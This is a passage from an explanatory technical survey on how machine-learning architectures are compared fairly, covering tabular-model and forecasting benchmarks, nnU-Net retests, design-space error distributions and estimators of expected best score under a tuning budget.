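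The order of the top models is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 25 points either way, so those of RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM overlap. In significance tests on the full benchmark and on subsets of it, Erickson and colleagues always found at least one neural network and one boosted-tree model in the leading group. The evidence therefore shows that neural networks caught up with boosted trees, but there is only weak evidence that they overtook them. Catching up also takes much more training time. CatBoost with default settings outranks a tuned RealMLP and needs about a thousandth of the training time.

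The models got equal numbers of trials, but other conditions differed. The inventors of the three networks provided their search spaces, while Erickson and colleagues assembled those for the boosted trees from earlier work and their own additions. One member of the team also helped to invent RealMLP. Hardware mattered too, because each configuration had a one-hour limit. About 16% of TabM and ModernNCA runs reached that limit on CPUs, compared with fewer than 0.1% on the GPUs used for the ranking.

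### A new family that outranks tuned baselines

Since then, untuned models have taken the top places on the TabArena leaderboard. The company Neuralk-AI (2026) reports in *Seldon TFM family* that on 16 November 2026, the top twelve of the leaderboard's 109 entries all used default settings. The leaders are tabular foundation models, most of which are prior-data fitted networks like GraphPFN, pretrained on artificial tables.

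Foundation models have a large lead over the tuned models of 2025. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rates 99 methods on the same benchmark. The foundation model Kumo-Tabular has an Elo rating of 1,957 with default settings, while the tuned and ensembled versions of RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM have 1,476, 1,422 and 1,411. Its 481-point lead over RealMLP corresponds to winning about 94% of pairings. The three older models rank in the same order as in 2025, but their ratings are lower because Elo depends on which other models are included.

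*TabFM* (2026) reports a similar result for another foundation model, in a pool of 67 configurations that included tuned trees and tuned neural networks. TabFM also won 72.1% of its comparisons with AutoGluon, a program that had up to four hours per task to train and combine many models.

The baselines had 201 configurations and an ensemble, while each foundation model had one configuration, so a lack of baseline tuning cannot explain these leads. Developers try many designs before releasing a foundation model, and some may test them on TabArena's public datasets. Choosing designs this way could inflate the foundation models' ratings somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 500 points.

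The leads are weaker evidence about architecture, because pretraining also contributes to them. Cheng and colleagues started from a foundation model, TabICLv2, and changed both its architecture and the artificial tables used to train it. Together the changes raised its rating on regression tasks (predicting numbers) by 336 points, while the new training tables alone raised it by 228.

The ranking also depends on the choice of datasets. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) assembled 142 datasets, including larger tables and tasks where the test data come from a later period or from new groups, such as hospitals absent from the training data. It compared three untuned foundation models with eight older models, tuned with 25 random configurations and ensembled. The foundation models were significantly better than the older ones on 50% of the datasets, matched the best older model on another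 20%, and were clearly worse on 30%.

Purucker and colleagues then tested which properties of a dataset predicted the rank of the best foundation model. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and having test data from new groups were significant. The older models had an eighth as many random trials as in TabArena, so more tuning would probably strengthen their wins on such data. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops foundation models, so the results unfavourable to those models are more credible.

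Data preparation changed the order as well. For some of the grouped datasets, the team removed the column that identifies each row's group. Keeping that column produced a ranking whose Kendall correlation with the original was only 0.43, so more than a quarter of model pairs swapped places.

Newer foundation models have since done better on this collection. They held the top places on its 44 regression datasets in the ranking that Cheng and colleagues published at the end of October 2026. That ranking averages over tables of all sizes, so it does not show whether foundation models are now best on the largest ones.

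### Forecasting without a consistent winner

In long-term forecasting, a model reads a series of past values, such as hourly temperatures, and predicts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 values. Papers introducing recent models usually report that the new model wins most comparisons. In their original papers, PatchTST won 87.5% of comparisons on mean squared error, TimeXer 85.7% and TimeMixer up to 93.8%. These claims could all be true if each model beat the ones before it.

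Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, retested those three models, along with iTransformer and DLinear, on 14 datasets. DLinear is a simple linear model, TimeMixer uses small feed-forward networks, and the other three are transformers. They tuned the input length, width, number of layers and learning rate using an adaptive search with 40 trials, which stopped unpromising trials early. They then trained the best configuration with three seeds. In total, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

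No model won consistently. By mean squared error, the five models had average ranks between 2.93 and 3.21, close to the 3 each would average if they were equally good. The average errors differ much more, because one dataset can dominate an average. TimeMixer's average error is 2,408, compared with less than 1 for every other model, because its training failed on an exchange-rate dataset.

A single dataset also produced iTransformer's apparent lead. Its average error across all 14 datasets is 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer. On MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, iTransformer has an error of 1.69 and the next best model has 3.65. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.48 for iTransformer, 0.49 for TimeXer, 0.50 for PatchTST and 0.51 for DLinear. The MotorImagery result may well reflect a real strength of iTransformer, but one dataset is not enough to support a claim about forecasting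 in general.

Leaving out one forecast length also changes the winner. Brigato and colleagues tried this on six popular datasets, with these average errors for four of the models:

| Forecast length left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

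TimeXer has the lowest average error in two rows, and DLinear and iTransformer in one each. Most of the margins are tiny, but DLinear wins more clearly because its winning row leaves out length 336, where its error is unusually high. Each row averages three of the four forecast lengths, so DLinear's four averages add up to the sum of its errors at all four lengths, 1.689. Subtracting three times 0.335, its average without length 336, leaves an error of about 0.68 at that length. The same calculation gives about 0.47 at length 720. Forecasts normally get worse further ahead, so DLinear's result at 336 probably reflects a poor configuration or a failed run. Better tuning at that one length might have changed its place in the full comparison.

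The search space explains some of the earlier leads. Researchers on one influential benchmark fixed the input at 96 past values to treat all models alike, although DLinear's inventors had warned that the model underfits with fewer than 336. In Brigato and colleagues' test on weather data, tuning lowered DLinear's error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that most methods are compared at an input length of 96, but the best length differs between models and datasets.

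Tuning reversed the order of iTransformer and PatchTST on TSLib, a widely used forecasting benchmark whose results Brigato and colleagues review. When all models shared the same settings, iTransformer came first with an average error of 0.342 and PatchTST third with 0.373. After a separate search for each model, PatchTST came first with 0.305 and iTransformer third with 0.317. The TSLib team did not give details of the search, so it is unclear whether each model had the same number of trials.

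Brigato and colleagues combined iTransformer and PatchTST into a model named iPatch to show how easily a new model can look like a winner. It had the best average rank of the six models. They used a Friedman test to check whether the differences in average rank were larger than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.95, so equally good models would show differences at least this large 95% of the time. The models may still differ slightly, since 14 datasets are too few to detect small differences.

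In pairwise comparisons of the models, the only significant result was that iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two equally good models would split 14 datasets at least that unevenly about 5.7% of the time. Six models form 15 pairs, so about 0.9 such results would be expected by chance.

In the published version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the team extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks, and again found that small changes in the set-up could overturn claims of progress. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues argue in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) that researchers often dismiss important design differences as implementation details, so a new architecture may get credit for an improvement that came from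 something else. They think the same problem affects foundation models for forecasting.

### Transformers, Mamba and the U-Net in medical imaging

Medical segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to an organ or a tumour. The standard network is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it to label every point. In 2018 a German team released nnU-Net, a program that configures a U-Net automatically for each dataset. Researchers later reported that transformers and Mamba-based networks did better.

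Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retested 19 methods on six datasets. They trained each method on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory and used five-fold cross-validation, in which every scan serves once for validation. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted region A and the true region B:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

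The table gives it in per cent for three datasets, along with the average over all six. KiTS has images of kidney tumours, AMOS of abdominal organs and ACDC of hearts.

| Network | Type | KiTS | AMOS | ACDC | Average of six | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | Convolutional | 86.0 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 9 |
| MedNeXt, smaller filters | Convolutional | 88.3 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 88.1 | 68 |
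| CoTr | Transformer hybrid | 84.6 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 85.8 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR, version 2 | Transformer | 84.1 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 85.3 | 15 |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 75.9 | 81.6 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 8 |
| U-Mamba, Mamba in the middle | Mamba | 86.2 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 24 |
| The same network without Mamba | Convolutional | 86.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 87.1 | 24 |

The reported advantage of transformers disappeared. Isensee and colleagues tested four transformer networks within the nnU-Net software on the six datasets. The transformers beat the original nnU-Net in only two of the 24 comparisons, both on ACDC. However, MedNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, kept its lead over the original on all six datasets. It took more than seven times as long to train, and part of its advantage came from the resolution to which the team had rescaled the scans.

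U-Mamba's lead over the original nnU-Net also survived, but its Mamba layers were not responsible. U-Mamba had added both shortcut connections and Mamba layers, and had been compared with a network that had neither. When Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba layers and changed nothing else, the average score stayed at 87.1. The shortcuts probably produced the gain, so this correction concerns the baseline's architecture more than its tuning.

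Isensee and colleagues did not run a hyperparameter search in the medical retest. They used each method's automatic configuration if it had one. Otherwise they used the published settings for the most similar dataset or the defaults, and lowered the learning rate where training failed to converge. The transformers could improve with a proper search. Isensee and colleagues maintain nnU-Net, and they had to adapt SwinUNETR to it because SwinUNETR's published instructions were incomplete.

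Configuration can matter more than architecture in medical image segmentation. On KiTS, SwinUNETR scored 81.3% in nnU-Net but 52.8% in Auto3DSeg, another program that configures networks automatically. This 28.5-point gap is more than twice the range among the architectures tested in nnU-Net on the same dataset. It reflects each program's whole training recipe, including pretrained weights that only Auto3DSeg used. nnU-Net's recipe was not always better, since SwinUNETR scored slightly higher in Auto3DSeg on AMOS.

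Compute had a smaller effect, which also depended on the dataset. Isensee and colleagues trained a U-Net with shortcut connections at three sizes. From the smallest to the largest, training time rose from 12 to 66 hours and the KiTS score from 86.8% to 88.7%. On BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans, the score fell slightly. A team that compares a large new network with the small original nnU-Net on KiTS could therefore credit the architecture with a gain that came from extra compute.

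Isensee and colleagues also measured how well each dataset separates the methods. They divided the standard deviation of the different methods' scores by the standard deviation of one method's scores across the five folds. KiTS, AMOS and ACDC had high ratios. BTCV, with only 30 scans, had a ratio below one, and on BraTS nearly every method scored about the same. Yet in several papers that claimed a better architecture, BTCV or BraTS made up at least half of the benchmark.

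The ratio probably overstates how noisy the datasets are for direct comparisons. Some folds contain harder scans, which lower every method's score, but this effect cancels out when researchers compare two methods on the same fold. Even so, the typical paper claiming a better architecture used only three datasets, so one unsuitable dataset could easily determine which architecture wins.

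## What does the full distribution of results show that the best score hides?

Radosavovic and colleagues compare families of networks by all the scores from a search instead of only the best one. The full set of scores shows how easily a researcher can find a good network in each family, and whether the family's top score is typical or exceptional.

### Drawing and reading the curve

The researcher first defines a search space for each family, which Radosavovic and colleagues call a design space. In their ResNets, each of the three stages has one of 9 depths, from 1 to 24 blocks, and one of 12 widths, from 16 to 256 channels. That makes 9 × 12 = 108 options per stage and 108³ = 1,259,712 networks. The researcher then draws n networks uniformly at random from this space, trains them all with the same recipe, and plots the fraction with an error below e, for every value of e:

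F(e) = (1/n) Σ 1[eᵢ < e]

eᵢ is the error of network i, and 1[eᵢ < e] equals 1 if that error is below e and 0 otherwise. F is called the empirical distribution function. It rises from 0 to 1 as e increases, and a higher curve at a given e means that a larger share of the networks have error below e. The best networks are at the bottom left, where the curve first rises above 0.

Radosavovic and colleagues compared ResNets with plain networks that had the same blocks but no shortcut connections, training 25,000 of each on CIFAR-10. More than 80% of the ResNets had an error below 8%, but only about 15% of the plain networks did. At those rates, a researcher would have to train 2 random ResNets or 19 random plain networks for a 95% chance of getting below 8%, a difference that comparing the best score from each group would not reveal.

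If one family's curve is higher at every error level, its expected best error is lower whenever both families get the same number of random trials. Statisticians call this relation stochastic order. *deep-significance* (2022) describes a software package for comparing neural networks and explains a relaxed version called almost stochastic order, which lets the curves cross and measures how much they violate stochastic order.

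When two families' cumulative error curves cross, the better family depends on the error a researcher needs to reach and the number of trials they can run. Suppose 90% of family A's networks have an error below 8% and 2% have an error below 5%. For family B, the figures are 60% and 10%. A researcher with time for one trial is more likely to get below 8% with A. With 20 trials, the chance of getting at least one network below 5% is 88% with B and 33% with A.

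### Measuring the gap between two curves

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two curves:

D = max over e of | F₁(e) − F₂(e) |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between two samples in the fraction of networks below any given error. It is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if every network in one sample has a lower error than every network in the other. Radosavovic and colleagues computed it for samples of 100 and 1,000 ResNets from the same search space, where comparing only the best scores had usually favored the larger sample. D was 0.079, so the fractions differed by at most 7.9 percentage points at any error level. The p-value was 0.60, which means that two samples of these sizes from one distribution would differ at least this much 60% of the time.

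A high p-value does not prove that two families are equally good. With samples of 100 and 1,000, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if D exceeds about 0.14. One family could have 10 percentage points more good networks than another, and the test would often miss it.

The test is also weak at the ends of the curve, where the best networks are. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) gives an extreme example of testing whether 20 observations come from a given distribution. Even if the five lowest are below anything that distribution could produce, the test does not reject the hypothesis at the 10% level.

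Linden (2026), in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests*, measured this weakness in simulations for studies that compare groups of people. When one of three groups differed from the others only in the tail of the distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the difference barely more often than its 5% false-alarm rate, even with 4,000 observations. The Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to gaps near the ends of the curve, detected it 62% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the best of the three tests Linden tried at detecting differences in the middle of the distribution.

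Suppose 5% of the networks in family B have lower error than every network in family A, and the two cumulative error curves are otherwise as close as that allows. The largest gap between the curves, D, is then only 0.05, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on samples of 100 and 1,000 networks would usually show no significant difference. Yet the best of 100 random networks from B would beat everything in A with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A researcher who wants the lowest possible error should therefore look at the lower end of the curves directly, whatever the test result.

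### Correcting for size

Larger networks tend to have lower errors, so a search space with many large networks gets a higher curve even if its design is no better. Radosavovic and colleagues correct for this by dividing the range of sizes into k bins and weighting the networks so that every bin counts equally. If bin j contains m_j of a family's networks, each of them gets the weight

w = 1 / (k × m_j)

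The corrected curve adds up the weights of the networks with an error below e, instead of counting each network as 1/n.

Take a sample of four networks from family A, with two size bins:

| Network | Size | Error (%) | Weight before correction | Weight after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 7 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | Small | 8 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | Small | 9 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | Large | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

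Only network 4 has an error below 6.5%, so the correction raises F(6.5) from 25% to 50%. A hypothetical sample from family B has one small network with an error of 8% and three large ones with errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. The correction lowers its F(6.5) from 75% to 50%. Family B appeared far better before the correction only because it had more large networks, since in both samples the small networks average 8% error and the large ones 5%.

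The correction makes the curve less precise when a bin contains few networks. In family A, network 4 carries half the total weight, so if it had trained badly and had an error of 7%, the corrected F(6.5) would have dropped from 50% to zero. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For family A it is 3, so the four weighted networks give about as much precision as three unweighted ones. If a bin is empty for one family, the correction cannot work.

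Two ResNeXt search spaces show the effect in practice. Both describe the same family and differ only in the allowed values:

| Search space | Blocks per stage | Channels | Groups | Possible networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-A | 1 to 16 | 16 to 256 | 1 to 4 | 11 million |
| ResNeXt-B | 1 to 16 | 64 to 1,024 | 1 to 16 | 53 million |

Before the correction for size, ResNeXt-B has a much higher fraction of good networks at every error level. Radosavovic and colleagues corrected for size by number of weights and, separately, by compute (the multiplications and additions needed to process an image). Either correction closed most of the gap. They suggest the small remaining gap comes from ResNeXt-B's wider networks and larger number of groups. A researcher comparing the uncorrected curves of two differently named families might have credited such a gap to the architecture.

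The standard p-values of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test do not apply to weighted curves, and Radosavovic and colleagues report only D for them. Linden obtains p-values for weighted data by repeatedly shuffling the group labels and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. For curves corrected by size, a researcher would need to shuffle labels only within each size bin, so that each family keeps its original mix of sizes.

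### Search spaces for automatic design

Radosavovic and colleagues used corrected curves to compare five search spaces for automatic network design: NASNet, AmoebaNet, PNAS, ENAS and DARTS. In all five, a network repeats a small cell, but they differ in the operations a cell may contain and how those operations connect. The spaces' inventors had mostly presented their work as progress in search algorithms. To compare only the spaces, Radosavovic and colleagues skipped the search and trained about 1,000 random networks from each on CIFAR-10.

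DARTS had the best curve overall, and NASNet and AmoebaNet clearly had the worst. At some error level, the fractions of DARTS and NASNet networks below it differed by 51 percentage points. The newer spaces had better curves than the two oldest, partly because their inventors had removed unhelpful options. PNAS, for example, left out five operations that the NASNet search had never selected. Some of the improvement credited to newer search algorithms may therefore have come from the spaces they searched.

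The curves of PNAS and ENAS crossed. ENAS had more networks at both extremes, and PNAS had more in the middle. A single number such as the average error would hide this.

Radosavovic and colleagues then compared DARTS with ResNeXt, a hand-designed family, and the result depended on how they measured network size. By number of weights, ResNeXt-B matched DARTS, at a distance of 0.09. By compute, DARTS was slightly ahead. When they repeated the experiment on ImageNet with about 100 networks per space, the five automatic-design spaces kept their order. ResNeXt-B again matched DARTS by number of weights, but the automatic-design spaces were considerably ahead by compute.

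The match on CIFAR-10 is also inexact, though the two spaces are close. For two unweighted samples of 1,000 networks, any distance above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so 0.09 would indicate a real difference. But the weights reduce the effective sample size, which raises that threshold by an unknown amount.

But ResNeXt-A was worse than DARTS under both corrections, so the ResNeXt family ties with DARTS or loses to it depending on the values the researcher allows for width and groups.

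### How many networks the method needs

Radosavovic and colleagues found that a curve based on 10 networks was very noisy, one based on 100 was a reasonable approximation, and one based on 1,000 looked the same as one based on 10,000. The distance between the curve for 100 networks and the curve for the full set of 25,000 was about 0.1. This agrees with theory, which gives a curve from 100 random networks at least a 95% chance of being within 0.14 of the true curve everywhere, and a curve from 1,000 the same chance of being within 0.04. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to separate DARTS from NASNet but not to rank two similar families.

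Training 500 small networks on CIFAR-10 took about 250 GPU-hours, or about half a GPU-hour each. Training a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 192 GPU-hours, and some automatic searches on CIFAR-10 had used on the order of 100,000.

The method does not require repeated runs of each network. Radosavovic and colleagues averaged the errors of 5,000 networks over one, two or three runs. The resulting curves differed by less than 0.009, because seed noise mostly cancels out over thousands of networks.

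### From measuring families to designing one

A year later, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues used the curves to design a new family of networks in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020). They started with AnyNet, a very broad space of networks with four stages. Each stage has four hyperparameters: the number of blocks, their width, the size of their groups, and how much each block narrows its input. These 16 hyperparameters allow about 10¹⁸ networks.

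"Designing Network Design Spaces" simplified a space of architectures one rule at a time. After each change, it trained 500 random networks from the space on ImageNet for 10 epochs and plotted the share of networks below each error level, to check whether this curve had stayed the same or risen. Using the same narrowing ratio or group size in every stage left the curve almost unchanged, so both hyperparameters could be shared. Requiring each stage to be at least as wide as the one before it raised the curve substantially, and a similar rule for depth raised it further. In the best networks, width also grew roughly in a straight line from block to block. Building this pattern into the space produced RegNet, with 6 hyperparameters and about 300 million networks.

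Ten epochs is far too short to train a competitive network, but *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that teaches the method, explains that intermediate results are a reliable enough guide to final accuracy. Each step also needs little compute, since training 500 networks this briefly takes about as much as five ordinary ResNet-50 runs. To check that their rules were not specific to these conditions, Radosavovic and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger networks, longer training, a fifth stage and other types of block. RegNet had the best curve and the original AnyNet the worst in every case.

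They finally compared individual RegNets with EfficientNet, a leading family from automatic search. They took the best of 25 random RegNets at each level of compute and trained both families for 100 epochs with a basic recipe. For fairness, they searched for EfficientNet's learning rate and weight decay separately. The table shows ImageNet errors in per cent for the version of RegNet called RegNetY:

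| EfficientNet version | EfficientNet, published | EfficientNet, basic recipe | RegNetY of similar compute, basic recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 23.7 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| B2 | 20.2 | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| B4 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| B5 | 16.7 | 21.5 | 20.1 |

EfficientNet wins at the small sizes and RegNet at the large ones, but the basic recipe seems to work poorly for large EfficientNets. B5 uses more than twice the compute of B4. Its error is 0.7 points lower than B4's in the published results but 0.3 points higher under the basic recipe. The published results came from longer training with more regularisation, neither of which the separate search varied. RegNet's lead at the largest size may therefore be partly due to the recipe, and the experiment does not show which family would win if both used the stronger recipe. RegNet's speed advantage is more certain, since the largest RegNets run up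 to five times as fast as EfficientNets of similar compute.

### A higher curve does not mean a better best network

The AnyNet experiments also show a limit of the method. Each rule about width and depth raised the curve, but the rules only remove networks from the space, so they cannot produce a better network than the best one in the original space. A researcher can therefore improve a family's curve by deleting poor configurations, without improving the family's best possible score.

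Limiting a search space to values that work well makes good networks easier to find. Radosavovic and colleagues found that about 32 random draws from RegNet were likely to include a good network. But it also makes distribution curves easy to misuse when comparing architecture families. The inventors of a new architecture know which values work and can leave out the rest, while they may give the baseline a wide, unrefined space. The new family will then have the higher curve even if both can reach the same lowest error.

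The distribution also depends on how the networks are sampled. Radosavovic and colleagues spaced the allowed widths of their ResNets by roughly equal factors, so half of the 12 values are below 64 channels. Spacing them by equal amounts would have put only three below 64, producing wider networks on average and probably a higher curve before correcting for size. That correction removes much of the effect of sampling, but not the effect of how the width is divided among the stages.

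Radosavovic and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that people often want only the best network, for example when a company will run one model for millions of users. For that company, a family with a few excellent networks and many bad ones could be the right choice.

### One learning rate for every family

The 2019 curves show how results vary with network structure, not with training settings. Radosavovic and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.1 and used a single weight decay for every family on CIFAR-10. They chose these values after training 5,000 networks from each of three spaces (plain networks, ResNets and DARTS) with random learning rates and weight decays. The same region of learning rates and weight decays worked best in all three spaces.

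This check is stronger than most, but it did not include ResNeXt or the other four automatic-design spaces. All the families were convolutional and used the same optimiser and a fixed recipe. A different recipe can change the gap between families, as the comparison of ResNet-110 with DARTS showed.

One setting may not suit every family, as results for image transformers show. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) drew the same kind of curve for single networks, training each with 64 random pairs of learning rate and weight decay. Standard image transformers, which first cut the image into 16 by 16 pixel squares, were more sensitive to these settings than modern convolutional networks. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the cutting step with about five small convolutional layers, and removed one transformer block to keep the compute equal, sensitivity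 fell to nearly the level of the convolutional networks and ImageNet accuracy rose by one to two points.

A learning rate chosen for convolutional networks could therefore lower the whole curve of a standard image transformer. Drawing the learning rate at random along with the structure avoids this if the range suits both families. The curve then reflects both the quality of the structures and their sensitivity to training settings.

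### The curve changes with model size

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied the full distribution of scores for transformer language models and found that its shape depends strongly on model size. They trained models with random hyperparameters and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable score. The share grew from 7.9% for models with 4 million weights to 28.1% for models with 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding such a configuration, a researcher would need 37 random trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. An architecture that looks hard to tune in a small experiment may therefore be much easier to tune at full size.

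Lourie and colleagues then used the method on the old question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The original design places them after each shortcut connection (post-norm), and most later designs place them before each block of computation (pre-norm). They trained 128 random configurations of pre-norm at each of three model sizes. For post-norm they trained about 512 at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The experiment used about as much compute as five runs of a model with a billion weights. The unequal numbers of configurations would bias a comparison of best scores, but in a comparison of distributions they affect only the precision.

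As the models grew, the pre-norm scores formed a clear peak near the best score. The post-norm scores improved only slightly, and many stayed in a second peak at worse scores. Pre-norm is therefore easier to tune, and this advantage grows with model size, at least up to 134 million weights.

We cannot tell from the distributions which design would be better in a very large model after a thorough search. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves of best score against size and extended them beyond the tested sizes. If each design has its own limit, post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm, but if both approach the same limit, pre-norm stays ahead. Estimates of the limit vary too widely between samples to show which forecast is right. Lourie and colleagues recommend pre-norm anyway, partly because a theoretically better design will perform worse if nobody can find good hyperparameters for it.

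## How does the winner depend on the number of configurations tried?

An architecture family's tuning curve shows the best score to expect after trying a given number of random configurations. The distribution of the family's scores determines this curve. When the curves of two families cross, the winner depends on how many configurations the researchers tried.

### The best of k trials

Suppose a researcher draws k configurations independently from a search space, and F(y) is the probability that a single configuration scores y or less. The best of the k scores is at most y only if all k of them are, so

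P(best of k ≤ y) = F(y)ᵏ

Now suppose that family A's scores range evenly from 78 to 82 and family B's from 60 to 84. The expected best of k such scores lies a fraction k/(k + 1) of the way up the range:

expected best of A = 78 + 4k/(k + 1)

expected best of B = 60 + 24k/(k + 1)

| Trials per family | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
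| 9 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| 19 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| 99 | 82.0 | 83.8 |

Architecture A leads for up to eight trials, the two tie at nine, and B leads from ten onwards. A is the better choice for someone with time for five trials, and B for someone with time for fifty.

With nine trials each, the two architectures have the same average best score. In a single comparison at that budget, B finishes ahead 61% of the time, but its losses are larger on average than its wins. The median best scores, found where F(y)ᵏ equals one half, cross earlier, between six and seven trials.

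The point where B catches up with A also changes if their trials take different amounts of computing time. If a trial of B takes twice as long as a trial of A, and both families get the same total computing time, B catches up only after about 20 trials of A and 10 of B.

### Estimating the curve from one search

In a real comparison F is unknown, and repeating a whole search many times to find the average best score would cost too much. Dodge and colleagues showed in 2019 that the scores from one random search are enough for an estimate. Let P(V ≤ v) be the share of the observed validation scores that are v or lower, and P(V < v) the share below v. The estimated best of n trials is

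Σ v × [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

with one term for each distinct score v. The bracket is the estimated probability that the best of n trials is exactly v.

If a search produces four scores, 70, 74, 78 and 82, the estimate for n = 1 is their plain average, 76. For n = 2, the bracketed terms are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 78.5. The estimate cannot exceed the highest observed score, 82. Dodge and colleagues do not extend the curve beyond the number of trials in the search.

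### Comparisons that change with the budget

In the sentiment task described earlier, a convolutional network overtook logistic regression at about ten trials, but after 50 trials each, its best validation accuracy was only slightly higher, at 40.5% compared with 39.8%. Each trial took 39 seconds on a graphics processor for the convolutional network and 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. All 50 trials of logistic regression therefore took as long as two trials of the convolutional network, so logistic regression stays ahead for much longer if the budget is measured in time instead of trials.

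Dodge and colleagues compared three ways to turn words into numbers for a sentiment classifier, measuring the budget in time. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers. ELMo, a pretrained network, computes the list from the whole sentence, and researchers can freeze its weights or fine-tune them on the new task. GloVe had the highest expected accuracy for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo for budgets between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo for budgets of around ten days. An earlier study had recommended freezing ELMo, but in this comparison that was the best choice only for the middle range of budgets.

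Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) also compared GloVe with ELMo on sentiment in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, with an LSTM classifier. They measured budget in trials, ignoring running time, and ELMo led at every budget. GloVe had an advantage at small budgets in the other experiment because it is faster.

Published scores may also reflect very different amounts of tuning. SciTail tests whether one sentence follows from another. In its original experiment, DGEM, a neural network introduced with the benchmark, scored higher than two other neural networks and a word-overlap baseline. Dodge and colleagues later ran a random hyperparameter search on all four models. The baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published accuracy in expectation, and DGEM needed about 20. With larger budgets, every model clearly exceeded its published accuracy, and the leader changed with the budget.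 The three neural networks had similar accuracy throughout, so the original experiment is weak evidence that DGEM is the best of them.

Matching the published score of BiDAF, a network that answers questions about a passage of text, took far more computation. The expected best score reached the published one after 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. BiDAF's inventors did not report how they tuned it, and Dodge and colleagues suspect they did it by hand. The 18 days are an estimate for a newcomer using random search over a space that Dodge and colleagues chose. The inventors knew their model well and may have needed much less time.

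### A biased estimate and an unbiased one

Tang and colleagues proved that the 2019 estimate is too low on average for every n above 1. The formula averages over all ordered sets of n scores, including sets that use the same trial more than once. With four scores and n = 2, four of the 16 ordered pairs repeat a trial, so the second score cannot improve on the first.

Their alternative uses only sets of n different trials. If the N scores in ascending order are v₁ to v_N, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

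Σ vⱼ × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Score vⱼ is the best of a set of n scores when the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 scores below it. Four scores form six pairs, and the best score is 74 in one pair, 78 in two and 82 in three. The estimate is the mean of these six best scores, which is 79.33 instead of 78.5.

The bias can change a ranking because it is larger for the family whose scores vary more. In the example above, the true expected best score from ten trials is 81.6 for family A and 81.8 for family B. The 2019 estimate, calculated from searches of ten trials, would average 81.5 for A and 80.7 for B, wrongly putting A ahead.

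Tang and colleagues found such an error with scores from real networks. They tuned a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) and an LSTM to classify Reuters news articles. They fitted a smooth distribution to each set of scores, treated these distributions as the truth, and simulated searches of 25 trials. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough trials. For budgets of 20 to 25 trials, the average 2019 estimate was still higher for the perceptron.

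However, an estimate that is right on average can be far off in a single search. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared the estimators by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. They simulated searches of 30 trials, with scores drawn from a bell curve. The unbiased estimate varied most from search to search, and the 2019 estimate had the lowest mean squared error.

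They also checked how often each estimate ranks the wrong model higher. They ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear classifier, and the convolutional network had the higher expected best score at every budget. They then drew many small searches of 15 to 30 trials from these results and compared the two models at the full budget of each small search. The unbiased estimate ranked the wrong model higher more often than the 2019 estimate did.

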